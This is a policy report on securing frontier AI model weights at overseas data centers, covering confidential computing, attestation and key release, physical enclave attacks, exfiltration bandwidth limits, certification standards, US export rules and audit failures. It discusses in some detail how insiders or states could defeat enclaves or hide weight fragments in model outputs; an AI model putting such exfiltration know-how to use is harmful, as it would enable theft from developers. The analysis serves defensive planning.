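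The key service compares the report with a list of approved values. According to Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the service withholds the key from a machine with unexpected firmware or disabled security features. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a reference design in which the report also contains a temporary public key that the enclave has just created. The service encrypts the weight key with this public key, so only that enclave can decrypt it, even though the message crosses the operator's network.

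The enclave can now decrypt the weights. In the simplest arrangement, only the accelerator decrypts them, and the main processor forwards data it cannot read. Otherwise, the processor decrypts the weights inside its own enclave and encrypts them again for the accelerator, which gives a thief two protected areas to attack. A model that fills a whole rack is harder to protect. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the connections between accelerators out of their paper. The program of the CC Summit (2026), a confidential computing conference, lists an Nvidia talk on the challenge of attesting dozens of accelerators, processors and switches as one system.

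| Step | Whom it stops | Who could still steal the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights arrive encrypted | Couriers, and technicians who pocket a disk | Developer's staff who handled the file before encryption |
| Hardware measures the program | An administrator who substitutes altered software | The engineer who wrote or built the approved program |
| Key service at home checks the report | An operator who turns protections off | Someone who has extracted a chip's signing key |
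| Key goes to one enclave | Network staff and remote support | A key custodian who can change the release rules |
| Enclave decrypts the weights | Administrators and visiting engineers who log in | A technician with long, unsupervised physical access |

At the fictional 100-megawatt site, 36 people could each copy the weights alone because the servers lacked working confidential computing. With it working, none of them could do so by logging in or plugging in a drive. The four key custodians would also move out of the host state's reach. If soldiers or a court ordered the local staff to hand over the weights, the staff could truthfully say they had no way to read them. But 66 people (the technicians, the administrators with a hall badge and the vendor engineers) would still handle the hardware.

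### Custodians and engineers at home

When the key is kept in the developer's home country, someone at the developer controls it instead of someone at the site. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that anyone who can edit the rules for releasing the key can in effect decrypt the weights. In their example, a thief takes over an administrator's cloud account, finds the encrypted weights in storage and gives himself access with a simple edit to the rules. The developer should require two people to approve any change to the rules and record every release of the key. It can also keep the key service offline until a machine needs to start. If each of the site's 600 racks restarts once a month, the service will receive about 20 requests a day, and a request outside the maintenance schedule will stand out.

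Who runs the key service matters as much as where it is located. A cloud company's key service is convenient, but the company has physical and network access to it and could bypass the rules. If the same company runs the data center abroad, keeping the key in its American branch gives little protection against the company. The developer can avoid this by running the service on its own machines, but it then has to build the service securely and protect its connection to the data center.

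Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 as meaning that the key must never leave the enclave. If that enclave is at the site, the key is in the host country, and the developer can no longer withhold it when a machine restarts. The developer could instead run the key service inside an enclave in its own country, so that the key's custodians could not read it either. It is unclear whether this would meet RAND's requirements, but it suits a site where the host state is a possible threat.

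The developer's own engineer is harder to exclude. If an engineer hides an instruction to send the weights out, the hardware will measure the malicious program correctly and the key service will approve it. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* lists malicious programs from the model's provider and flawed code among the threats the technology does not address. As one defense, the developer and the operator can read the source code, build the program separately and compare the results. The developer also has to remove old versions from the approved list. Otherwise a thief can start a retired version with a known flaw and get the key from the key service.

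Developers that run their own servers can choose a looser arrangement, which according to Nvidia shuts out the infrastructure's owner but still requires trusting the developer's host software and administrators. This could work when those administrators are in the developer's home country, but if they live in the host country, local staff can again read the weights.

### Physical attacks in 2025

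In 2025 several groups of researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat these protections. KU Leuven, a Belgian university, announced that its researchers and colleagues in Birmingham had done so on Intel and AMD servers with a part costing less than €50. They said data center maintenance staff, among others, could carry out such an attack without leaving a trace. The weakness is in the hardware design, so a software update cannot easily fix it.

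In October a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extended this kind of attack to newer servers. According to SecurityWeek, the work also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's accelerators, which relies on the main processor's enclave. Even if the key is stored in another country, a key service that accepts a false attestation report will send the key to the thief.

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of the product. Intel gives a similar answer in *TEE.fail* (2025), named after the attack. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) replied in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

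The companies' position is reasonable for a customer who mainly fears remote hackers and trusts the guards at the data center. At a site abroad, the guards are part of the threat, so Schneier has the better argument there. RAND also requires enclaves at SL4 and SL5 to withstand physical attacks, and the makers say these products are not designed to do that. The AI developer Cohere's *Security Model* lists attacks that need "deep physical access" as a remaining risk, but the Leuven result suggests that fairly limited access can be enough.

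Confidential computing is still worth having, because it forces a thief to tamper with a machine instead of just logging in. The operator can then concentrate on locked halls, escorts and alarms on the racks, although these measures won't stop a host state that orders the guards to leave.

Better hardware will take time, so anyone approving a site now should plan around the chips already on sale. *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the field's tasks and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 specialists to rate research areas, though only a few rated each one. Those who rated confidential computing and the management of weight keys considered both highly important, but doubted that $10 million over two years would bring significant progress on either.

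### A genuine chip in the wrong building

Attestation shows what software a server is running, but not normally where the server is. A thief could install the approved program on a genuine server in a private laboratory and then have unlimited time to attack the hardware.

SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes a related flaw, studied by a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which a client checks a legitimate server but sends its data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected working products, including a Meta system for WhatsApp. Encrypting the weight key so that only one enclave can open it is meant to avoid such diversions, but the developer should have specialists attack its own version before relying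 on it.

The key service can also refuse any machine that the developer has not registered. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes recent work that links attestation to evidence that the server is a particular registered machine in a secured data center. The fictional site has 43,200 accelerators, and its register would need an update each time a technician replaced one. The developer should approve each update itself, because a bribed technician could otherwise have a machine in another building added to the register.

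### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for setting such conditions. A developer signs a statement of where and how its weights may run, and the weights stay encrypted until the receiving machines prove that they comply. The developer can withdraw access later. In *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says that existing products protect the customer from the model, while the manifest "protects the model from the customer". For a site abroad, a shared format could turn some promises in the operator's contract into conditions that a machine must meet before it gets the key.

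There is little public evidence for the standard. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 accelerator and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public demonstration is an ordinary program that simulates both the key service and the protected machine, using invented evidence and a placeholder key. The standard's 91 test cases all pass, but they use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the accelerator. They show that the logic works as written but cannot show that a particular server is secure, so a developer would have to repeat the test on the machines it plans to use, including a full rack if the model needs one.

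OPAQUE also says that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. This makes it harder to hide an alteration in one build, but it doesn't show how secure the hardware is. A valid signature also can't show whether it came from the chip itself or from a thief who had extracted the chip's signing key. OPAQUE acknowledges this limit and refers users to the research on physical attacks.

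### Limits on outgoing data

An enclave has to send answers to users, and a flaw in its program could send the weights out by the same route. A strict security standard may therefore require that no interface could leak the weights within six months. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so for the illustrative 2-terabyte file the limit is

2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,768,000 seconds ≈ 127,000 bytes per second.

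That is 127 kilobytes, or about 1 megabit, per second. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that a thief could compress weights 16 to 100 times, which would lower the safe rate to between about 1.3 and 8 kilobytes per second. The limit therefore needs a wide margin.

A slow theft gives the operator more time to notice it. If the operator has a 1% chance of detecting the theft on any given day, a thief who needs six months has about a 16% chance of finishing undetected, compared with 93% for one who needs a week.

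One megabit per second is too little for a large site's answers. It carries roughly 21,000 words per second, or about half a word per second for each of the fictional site's 43,200 accelerators. Giving every rack its own allowance would provide enough capacity, but it would also make theft faster because every rack holds a complete copy of the file. A thief who controlled all 600 racks could take a different part from each and copy the whole file in a little over seven hours.

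It makes more sense to treat answers to users separately from other traffic. Logs, diagnostic files and maintenance sessions can share the one megabit. Answers pass through a gateway that checks their format, so a thief has to hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking replies to accounts he controls. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text service receives ten pages a day (5,000 words, or about 30 kilobytes). With 10,000 fake accounts and a tenth of each answer carrying hidden data, the thief would collect 30 megabytes a day and need about 183 years to get the uncompressed file. He could hide far more data in the answers of a service that sends images, speech or video.

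These figures assume that nobody bypasses the gateway, so the developer's staff at home should control its settings. A physical line that cannot carry more than the permitted amount would be safer for maintenance traffic. Brown and colleagues also assume that the thief cannot use a portable drive, so the site still needs encryption and searches at the door.

### Taking the key back

If the developer stops trusting a site, it can tell the key service to refuse further requests. This prevents machines there from loading the model the next time they start, but may not affect machines already running. Attestation typically happens once, at startup, according to Nvidia, and the machine holds the key from then on. A rack that restarts once a month could keep serving the model for weeks after the developer withdrew its approval.

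The developer can close this gap by making the permission expire. The program in the enclave requests renewal every few hours, and erases the key and the weights if it gets no reply. With a one-hour limit, losing the connection to the developer for an hour shuts down the service. With a 24-hour limit, the site survives most interruptions, but the weights could stay in memory for up to a day after someone seizes it. In a war or a coup, the connection may fail just when the developer most wants the weights erased. For its strongest models, a developer should therefore choose the short limit and accept the outages. Even then, a physical attack might stop the program from erasing the weights.

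The operator can also switch the machines off, and confidential computing does not prevent this. But a host state that wanted the weights would have good reason to keep the machines running.

Revoking a key does not protect weights that someone has already copied in readable form. It helps protect stolen encrypted files if the developer destroys the old key and nobody has copied that key. Switching to a new key protects only the files encrypted with it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that a thief may store encrypted weights until a way to decrypt them appears, such as a later leak of the key or a more powerful computer. Decryption would do less harm if it took ten years rather than a month.

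The developer should give each site a different key. It can then cut off one site without stopping the others, and a key that leaks in one country will not decrypt a disk stolen in another.

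## Choosing which security standards to require

A developer can decide from home which machines get a key, but it can't see who guards the data center abroad. For locks, hiring and escorts it depends on the operator, which will usually offer certificates as proof. The standards behind the common certificates were written to protect customer records, payment cards or government data, not model weights. They include some useful rules about insiders but leave operators a good deal of freedom over what the assessor examines.

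### Certificates an operator may already hold

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a service firm's controls, and the firm pays for it. Every report covers security, and the firm chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The firm describes its system and picks its controls, and the accountant judges whether those controls meet criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. For a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, commonly six to twelve months.

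The criteria set only loose requirements for guarding against insiders. They mention background checks only as one way to show that a firm hires suitable people, and they contain no two-person rule. A firm may also leave its suppliers' controls out of the report if it discloses the omission. If outside companies employ the 40 guards and 30 vendor engineers at the fictional 100-megawatt site, the report could omit the controls on 70 of the 182 people there.

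ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company using it assesses its own risks, then works through a list of 93 controls and explains in writing which ones it has left out. The list includes background checks before hiring and during employment, in proportion to the risk. It also includes separating conflicting duties, so that the person who requests access does not also approve it, which is weaker than two-person control. An accredited certifier issues a three-year certificate and does a shorter check each year. The certificate covers only the activities and locations in its stated scope, and the certifier may visit just a sample of a large company's sites. A certificate that covers an operator's headquarters may not cover its new building in another country.

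The payment-card companies wrote PCI DSS to protect card numbers, and it is the most concrete of the commercial standards. An operator must screen people before hiring them into jobs with access to card data, as far as local law allows. It must escort visitors, monitor sensitive areas with cameras or entry controls, and keep the records for at least three months. Where staff handle readable encryption keys by hand, no single person may know or control a whole key, a rule that would also suit the keys that encrypt model weights. But the standard applies only to systems that handle card data or affect their security, so an operator could pass without protecting model weights elsewhere in the same data center. The largest card businesses need an outside assessment, while many smaller ones assess themselves with a questionnaire.

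The NIST SP 800-53 catalog contains more than a thousand controls. FedRAMP, the US government's approval program for cloud services, selected about 410 of them for its High level, which is meant for data whose loss could do severe or catastrophic harm. Operators at this level must screen staff before giving them access, screen them again under set conditions, and apply security rules to contractors' staff. They must also separate duties, train everyone to recognize insider threats, and control entry to the building. The High level does not require two-person control, which the catalog lists as an optional control called "dual authorization".

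Under FedRAMP High, an accredited outside firm hired by the cloud company assesses the controls each year. FedRAMP High generally confines data to US territory or places under US jurisdiction, so a site in Abu Dhabi can follow the controls but can't normally obtain the approval. The program has been rebuilding its procedures since 2025 under the name FedRAMP 20x, and its labels may change, so a contract should name the list of controls and its revision, not just "High".

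The US rules on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) apply to companies that need access to classified information, and they concern a company's owners more than its staff. A company must disclose foreign shareholders, lenders, directors and income, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency decides whether a foreign interest could steer it. If so, the company may have to keep the owner away from sensitive work, for example by letting approved US citizens vote the owner's shares. A company outside the United States can't normally get clearance for this access. A developer could still use a similar approach by asking an operator to put the staff who have access to the data hall into a separate company whose managers the owner cannot replace at will, but this would not reduce the power of the host state's police over those staff.

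RAND wrote its security levels specifically for model weights, but no accredited body certifies a site as SL3 or SL4. An assessor could more easily test a site against the SL5 draft, because it builds on the NIST catalog.

| Standard | Staff vetting | Two-person control | Physical security | Assessor | Site coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The firm decides | Not required | Access limits, in the firm's own design | Accountant paid by the firm | The system the firm describes |
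| ISO/IEC 27001 | Before hiring and during employment, by risk | Not required, but separates duties | Entry controls and monitoring | Accredited certifier paid by the firm | Stated scope, possibly a sample of sites |
| PCI DSS | Before hiring, for access to card data | For readable keys handled by hand | Escorts, and cameras or entry controls | Outside assessor or self-assessment | Systems connected with card data |
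| NIST SP 800-53 with FedRAMP High | Before access, and again under set conditions | Optional in the catalog, outside the High selection | Entry controls, monitoring, escorts | Accredited firm, plus government review | The approved cloud service |
| FOCI rules | Clearances for key managers | Not covered | Separate rules for classified sites | US government | US companies with classified work |
| RAND SL3 to SL5 | Insider-threat program from SL3, integrity tests from SL4 | From SL3, for sensitive actions | Supervised access for everyone at SL5 | None | Wherever the weights are |

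A developer might accept an ISO certificate and a Type 2 SOC 2 report for a small or aging model, provided both name the data center. Weights whose theft would seriously hurt the developer need at least SL3, because RAND's measures against insiders begin at that level and neither the certificate nor the report guarantees them. For its strongest models, which a foreign state might want, the developer should plan for SL4 or higher and adapt the NIST controls to that level.

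### Supplement No. 10, written for weights abroad

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, published the most specific official conditions yet for storing weights in other countries, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule limited exports of AI chips to most of the world and, for the first time, controlled unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the export regulations listed what a company had to do to become a "validated end user", an approved data center company that could receive chips without a separate license for each shipment.

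Under BIS's text, an approved company could store controlled weights in the United States and 18 close allies. It could also store them in most other countries, but only at a site that was owned or operated by a company headquartered in the United States or one of those allies and that met the supplement's sections on baseline security, AI-specific cybersecurity and personnel. It could not store them in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Companies could train the controlled models only in the United States and the listed allies unless BIS agreed otherwise, but the supplement allowed them to run the models elsewhere.

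Stargate UAE would apparently have met the ownership condition for a site even though G42 is building it, since OpenAI and Oracle operate it.

The supplement used a stricter test for the approved company. It included the FOCI factors and added others, such as the company's finances, its record of unauthorized technology transfers and counterintelligence concerns about its managers. The company had to report shares or debt held by anyone headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. If its shares traded mainly on a US or allied exchange, it could leave out investments below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower, so the limit was $1 million for any company worth more than $100 million.

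This test covered influence from China and the other embargoed countries but not from the host state, which was a large gap. An operator controlled by the host state's security adviser could have passed, even though the adviser might be able to order the guards to open the door. The supplement did require "procedures in place to address and prevent seizure of chips", but a state could copy the weights without seizing the chips.

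For baseline security, sites had to follow the NIST controls in a way consistent with FedRAMP High, but they did not need FedRAMP approval, which a foreign site could rarely get. They also had to treat weights as information of the highest sensitivity. The bureau named nine controls in particular, including break-in tests of the building, round-the-clock guards, a security operations center and rules for outside contractors' staff, but not two-person control. Each year, an assessor recognized by FedRAMP had to attest that the site complied. The assessor also had to have completed a FedRAMP High certification for a cloud company, which would have ruled out newcomers.

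The supplement required weights to stay on devices that no other organization used. Ordinary cloud customers often share machines, so this rule removed one way for another tenant to attack the weights, but it did not exclude the operator's own administrators. The supplement also limited how fast data could leave through each interface, using the same six-month test used to calculate outgoing traffic at the fictional site.

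Server areas were not allowed to have windows, and each site needed either roving guards or an intrusion-detection system with a 15-minute response time. In 15 minutes, a thief copying one gigabyte per second could take 45% of the illustrative 2-terabyte file, three times as much as in the five minutes allowed by the SL5 draft.

The staff rules covered everyone with access to the site or its systems, but the specific checks applied to people with unescorted access to the data center. The company had to check them against US sanctions lists and exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of Macau or a D:5 country, or for an organization on US blacklists. People who had worked for ordinary companies from those countries needed further vetting for continuing ties.

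These checks address the fear of Chinese agents better than the insider crimes on record. Vong, the bribed Coinbase support staff in Indore, and a former officer of the host state's intelligence service would probably all have passed. The NIST controls would have added some screening, but they leave much of the detail to the operator. Read literally, the specific checks also did not cover the fictional site's ten remote administrators and 24 remote support workers, because none of them enters the building.

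The company also had to run a program to detect, assess and manage insider threats, following a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. This was the only part of the supplement that dealt directly with trusted employees who become corrupt after they are hired. The company had to tell the bureau whenever it failed to meet a requirement, keep records for five years and cooperate with the bureau's audits. It could lose its approved status in one country or worldwide, which gave the government more power over an operator than most private customers have.

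### How the supplement lost its force

No site ever had to comply with the rule. BIS (2025) set May 15, 2025 as the general compliance date and gave sites until January 15, 2026 to meet the sections on baseline security, cybersecurity and personnel. On May 13, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, according to the law firm Covington's briefing *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026).

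The text stayed in the regulations for another year and a half. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes the May 2025 press release as announcing that the department would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. In February 2026 the law firm Morgan Lewis warned in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) that this administration or a later one could still enforce the rule. Supplement No. 10 was still in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, in July 2026. A company planning a site during those months had to decide whether to build to a standard that nobody was enforcing.

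On November 19, 2026, BIS formally rescinded the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion Rule, stating in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that the rule "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that BIS also ended the control on weights by removing their export category.

The November rule almost certainly removed the supplement too, although the published summaries don't name it. The supplement entered the regulations through the AI Diffusion Rule as part of Part 748, which the November rule amends. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, reports that the bureau removed the data center program that the supplement served. Some of the supplement may have survived, because Morrison Foerster writes that the bureau removed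 "most of" the Diffusion Rule, and the bureau kept at least one license exception. But any text left by oversight would no longer support a control on weights. A lawyer should check the current Part 748 before a contract cites the supplement, and should copy the wanted text into the contract in any case.

### The export rules that replaced it

The US government now uses export controls mainly to decide who gets chips and who may use them remotely. The Commerce Department made the first big change of 2026 for the UAE on July 10, when it removed the country from Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which list countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), those listings had limited several license exceptions. The United States had already named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September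 2024, but that designation does not authorize any exports.

Covington reports that the July rule gave the UAE wider use of license exceptions and allowed certain Emirati parties to receive advanced chips without a license. Morgan Lewis stresses that chip access is limited to approved entities. Approval is therefore valuable to an operator, and the risk of losing it may encourage the operator to protect the site. But approval to receive chips is weak evidence about who can reach the weights on them.

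The November rule closed another gap by requiring a license to supply advanced chips when the supplier knows that they will go to a data center providing significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS (2026) announced the rule as a way to stop data centers in third countries from renting banned chips to Chinese companies that could not buy them. Such rentals had been allowed because the bureau had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

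"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the export rules' measure of chip speed. An Nvidia H100, a 2022 accelerator, scores 15,824, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The fictional site has 43,200 newer and faster accelerators, and would cross the threshold by renting less than 2% of them to a Chinese company. Morrison Foerster says the bureau counts linked data centers together, so if Emirati officials spread the later phases of the Abu Dhabi campus over several linked locations, renting small amounts at each one would not avoid the threshold. A data center that already served such customers must get a license within 90 days of the rule's effective date, which Gayed puts at February 17, 2027.

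The rule matters to a developer even if it has no Chinese customers of its own, because an operator that breaks it may lose access to new chips, including replacements for the machines that run the developer's model. The rule requires operators to examine who owns and controls their customers, but not to examine their own technicians.

The bureau also began to require licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in the US are exempt if the bureau receives the required reports. A developer can therefore get a site running faster in Malaysia with an American operator than with a local one. The American operator's head office is also within reach of American courts, though the local guards and technicians may be the same people either way.

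The UAE is not among the five. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule restored earlier license requirements for several country groups, including D:4, which the UAE had left four months before. Emirati companies without approval under the July rule need legal advice on how the two rules interact.

The government can also act without a new rule. In April 2025 it told Nvidia directly that the company needed a license to sell its H20 chip to China. A company that receives such a notice must comply immediately, so a developer should decide in advance what will happen to its weights at a site if the government suddenly restricts that country or operator.

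### What binds a developer now

As of December 2026, no general US export rule sets security conditions for storing a developer's weights abroad. Sanctions and older export prohibitions still bar a developer from giving its weights to a blacklisted company or shipping them to a country under a full embargo. Individual chip approvals can also carry conditions. When the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 and the Saudi company Humain in November 2025, it required both to meet security and reporting standards. These conditions bind the chip buyer, and a developer that rents space from the buyer may have no right to see them or to demand that the government enforce them.

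European law goes further for developers that offer their models in the EU. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure, wherever the servers are. The accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, lists measures for protecting unpublished weights, including encryption, limits on physical access, and background checks on staff and contractors who could access the weights. The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it has to show regulators that it meets the Act in another way. The code leaves many of the details of securing a particular site to the developer.

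California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders or outsiders, and to follow the practices they publish. The law sets no minimum requirements for guards, vetting or two-person control.

Section 1513 of the US defense act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it buys and include it in its contracts. The framework must cover insider risks and the theft of AI systems. Because it applies to developers through defense contracts, it won't protect a commercial model in Abu Dhabi unless the developer chooses to follow the same rules there. NIST has also been drafting adaptations of its control catalog for AI systems since 2025. These drafts aren't binding, but the parties to a contract can adopt their text.

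### What to write into the contract

Everything else depends on the contract between the developer and the operator. Supplement No. 10 is a good starting point because lawyers and engineers have already turned its aims into testable conditions, and it failed as a regulation for political reasons. The developer should copy its useful paragraphs in full into the contract and add terms for anything they don't cover.

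| Subject | Supplement No. 10 | What the contract should add |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | No influence from Macau or D:5 countries | Disclosure of host-state stakes and lenders, and a right to leave if control changes |
| Outside assessment | Yearly, by a FedRAMP-recognized firm | The developer picks the firm, gets the full report and names the building |
| Storage | Dedicated devices | Keys held in the developer's home country, and removal of visitors' administrator rights |
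| Staff vetting | Sanctions lists and past work for embargoed states | Proof of identity, outside business interests, repeat checks, and the same rules for remote staff |
| Two-person control | No rule of its own | Two approvers with different employers for anything that could expose weights |
| Insider-threat program | Required | Reports that go to the developer as well as the operator's managers |
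| Guards | 15-minute response with a detection system | Five minutes, with alarms that also sound at the developer |

Some operators will refuse to apply a developer's stricter rules. A data center with twenty customers can't easily run twenty vetting programs, and its ISO certificate may have satisfied every other customer. The developer can make its request easier to accept by limiting the strict rules to the halls that hold its weights and the people who can enter or administer them. At the fictional site, the rules would still cover guards and vendor engineers, but not the 30 people who run power and cooling outside the halls. A developer that rents the whole building has a much stronger case for strict rules than one that rents a few racks.

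Other clauses may conflict with local law. The host state may forbid some background checks, or forbid the operator to disclose a government order. The developer should have a local lawyer review each clause before signing, and should replace any control the law blocks with a technical one. For example, if an operator may not ask about a technician's finances, the developer can deny anyone in that job access to readable weights or keys.

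The contract also needs a quick remedy. Suing the operator for damages could take years, and the money would be of little use once a rival had the weights. The developer already controls the key service, so the contract should let it stop releasing keys on the day an assessment lapses, ownership changes or the operator refuses an inspection, without having to prove a theft first. The operator will want protection against a developer using this power to avoid paying rent. A fair compromise would keep rent due during a suspension and let an arbitrator outside the host state decide afterwards who pays for the lost time.

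## Testing whether an audit would find the problem

The contract can require a yearly assessment and let the developer stop releasing keys if the assessment lapses. These terms protect the weights only if the assessor checks the faulty lock or login, recognizes the fault and reports it. Auditors in other industries have failed at each of these steps, but researchers have found ways to make audits more accurate.

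### Who chooses and pays the auditor

For most certificates, the inspected company picks and pays the auditor. The best test of this arrangement comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories must hire a private firm to measure their emissions and send the results to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year trial with the regulator at 473 of these factories, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

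The researchers chose 233 of the factories at random and changed their audits in four ways. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without notice, usually about ten days later. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy, from 35,000 rupees per audit for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half. The other 240 factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

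The engineers then took the same unannounced readings at a sample of those other factories. There, 29% of audits had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it, where the regulator was less likely to look closely. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Several audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better firms. Factories audited under the new rules responded by cutting their pollution, and the dirtiest cut it most.

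Gujarat already had safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could inspect at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row. The regulator could also decertify dishonest auditors. But factories could shop around for a lenient auditor, and they paid 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, less than a proper set of measurements cost at most factories. Some auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported. A developer reading an operator's certificate should therefore ask how many days the assessors spent at the site and what they charged.

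Because the researchers made the four changes together, they can't tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another, since a higher fee achieves little if the factory can add a bribe, and re-checks deter little while auditors can still win customers by being lenient. A developer that adopts only one of the changes should expect a smaller improvement. Pollution is also easier to re-check than security, because a second engineer can measure the same chimney again but can't observe whether a guard was awake on a past shift.

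In 2016, Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill found a similar pattern in the records of nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when they had inspected the factory before, when they had less training or experience, and when the team was all male. A study of existing records can't fully rule out that the factories that paid for their own audits were better run. But the Gujarat trial, which assigned factories at random, also found that auditors were more honest when the factory did not hire them.

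At a data center abroad, the developer is the buyer, so it should choose and pay the assessor. It has the most to lose from a theft, but it may still want a clean report, for example just before it launches a model at the site or sells shares. Several developers that use the same operator could pay into a common fund and let a computer pick the assessor at random from an approved list. If only one developer uses the site, it could have the assessor send the full report to the developer and to its insurer or a government agency at the same time.

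### Satyam and evidence supplied by the audited company

Satyam Computer Services, in Hyderabad, was one of India's largest IT outsourcing companies. In September 2008 it won an international award for corporate governance. On January 7, 2009, its chairman, Ramalinga Raju, confessed that about 50 billion rupees (more than $1 billion) of the cash on its books did not exist. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had jurisdiction because Satyam's shares also traded in New York, managers had created more than 6,000 false invoices and forged bank statements to match.

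The standard way for auditors to discover missing cash is to write to the company's bank, which sends the balance directly back to them. The SEC found that Satyam's auditors, Indian affiliates of PricewaterhouseCoopers, had let the company's managers send out the letters and collect the replies. In 2011 the affiliates paid $7.5 million to settle with American regulators.

In 2008 the World Bank, one of Satyam's clients, barred the company from its contracts for eight years for giving improper benefits to bank staff. An audit of accounts is not designed to find such benefits, so even a competent auditor might have missed them.

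An assessor who asks the operator for a spreadsheet of everyone with access to the machines is relying on the operator much as Satyam's auditors relied on its managers. The assessor should copy the login and badge records directly from the systems and compare them with records the operator cannot edit. The best such record is the log of the developer's key service in its home country. At the fictional 100-megawatt site, monthly restarts should produce about 600 key releases a month, so a log showing 640 would leave 40 to be explained.

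Companies can also mislead an assessor during a test. In December 2025 a US grand jury indicted Danielle Hillmer, a former senior manager at a Virginia contractor, for major government fraud, wire fraud and obstructing a federal audit. Prosecutors allege that she misrepresented the security of a cloud platform used by several federal agencies, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Charges Former Executive in Criminal Case Alleging Cybersecurity Compliance Fraud*. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a large company that had employed her voluntarily told the government about problems with a subsidiary's submissions to an outside assessor. The charges are unproven, but they concern the kind of outside assessment that a developer might require of an operator.

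### Mass-produced SOC 2 reports

In March 2026 a former client of the start-up Delve accused it of faking such assessments on a large scale. Delve, which investors had valued at $300 million, sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other proof of compliance. In *Delve*, the client, under the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026), analyzed documents from a leaked spreadsheet, including 494 SOC 2 reports. The same sentence about device-scanning software appeared in 493 of them.

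The 259 Type 2 reports contained the same tests and the same conclusions. Each stated that there had been no significant changes in key staff during the audit period, so the auditor could not test how the company communicated such changes. Even if 99% of clients had no such changes, the chance that all 259 had none would be about 7%. DeepDelver also found drafts that contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had described its own systems. One client had replaced the standard description with a detailed account of its own security, but its report had the same tests and conclusions as the others.

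DeepDelver's company negotiated the price down from $15,000 to $6,000. The deal included a SOC 2 report, ISO 27001 certification and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the client's systems. Spending the full $6,000 on the penetration test would have paid the testers $30 an hour and left nothing for the two audits. As in Gujarat, the price was probably too low for anyone to have done all the promised work.

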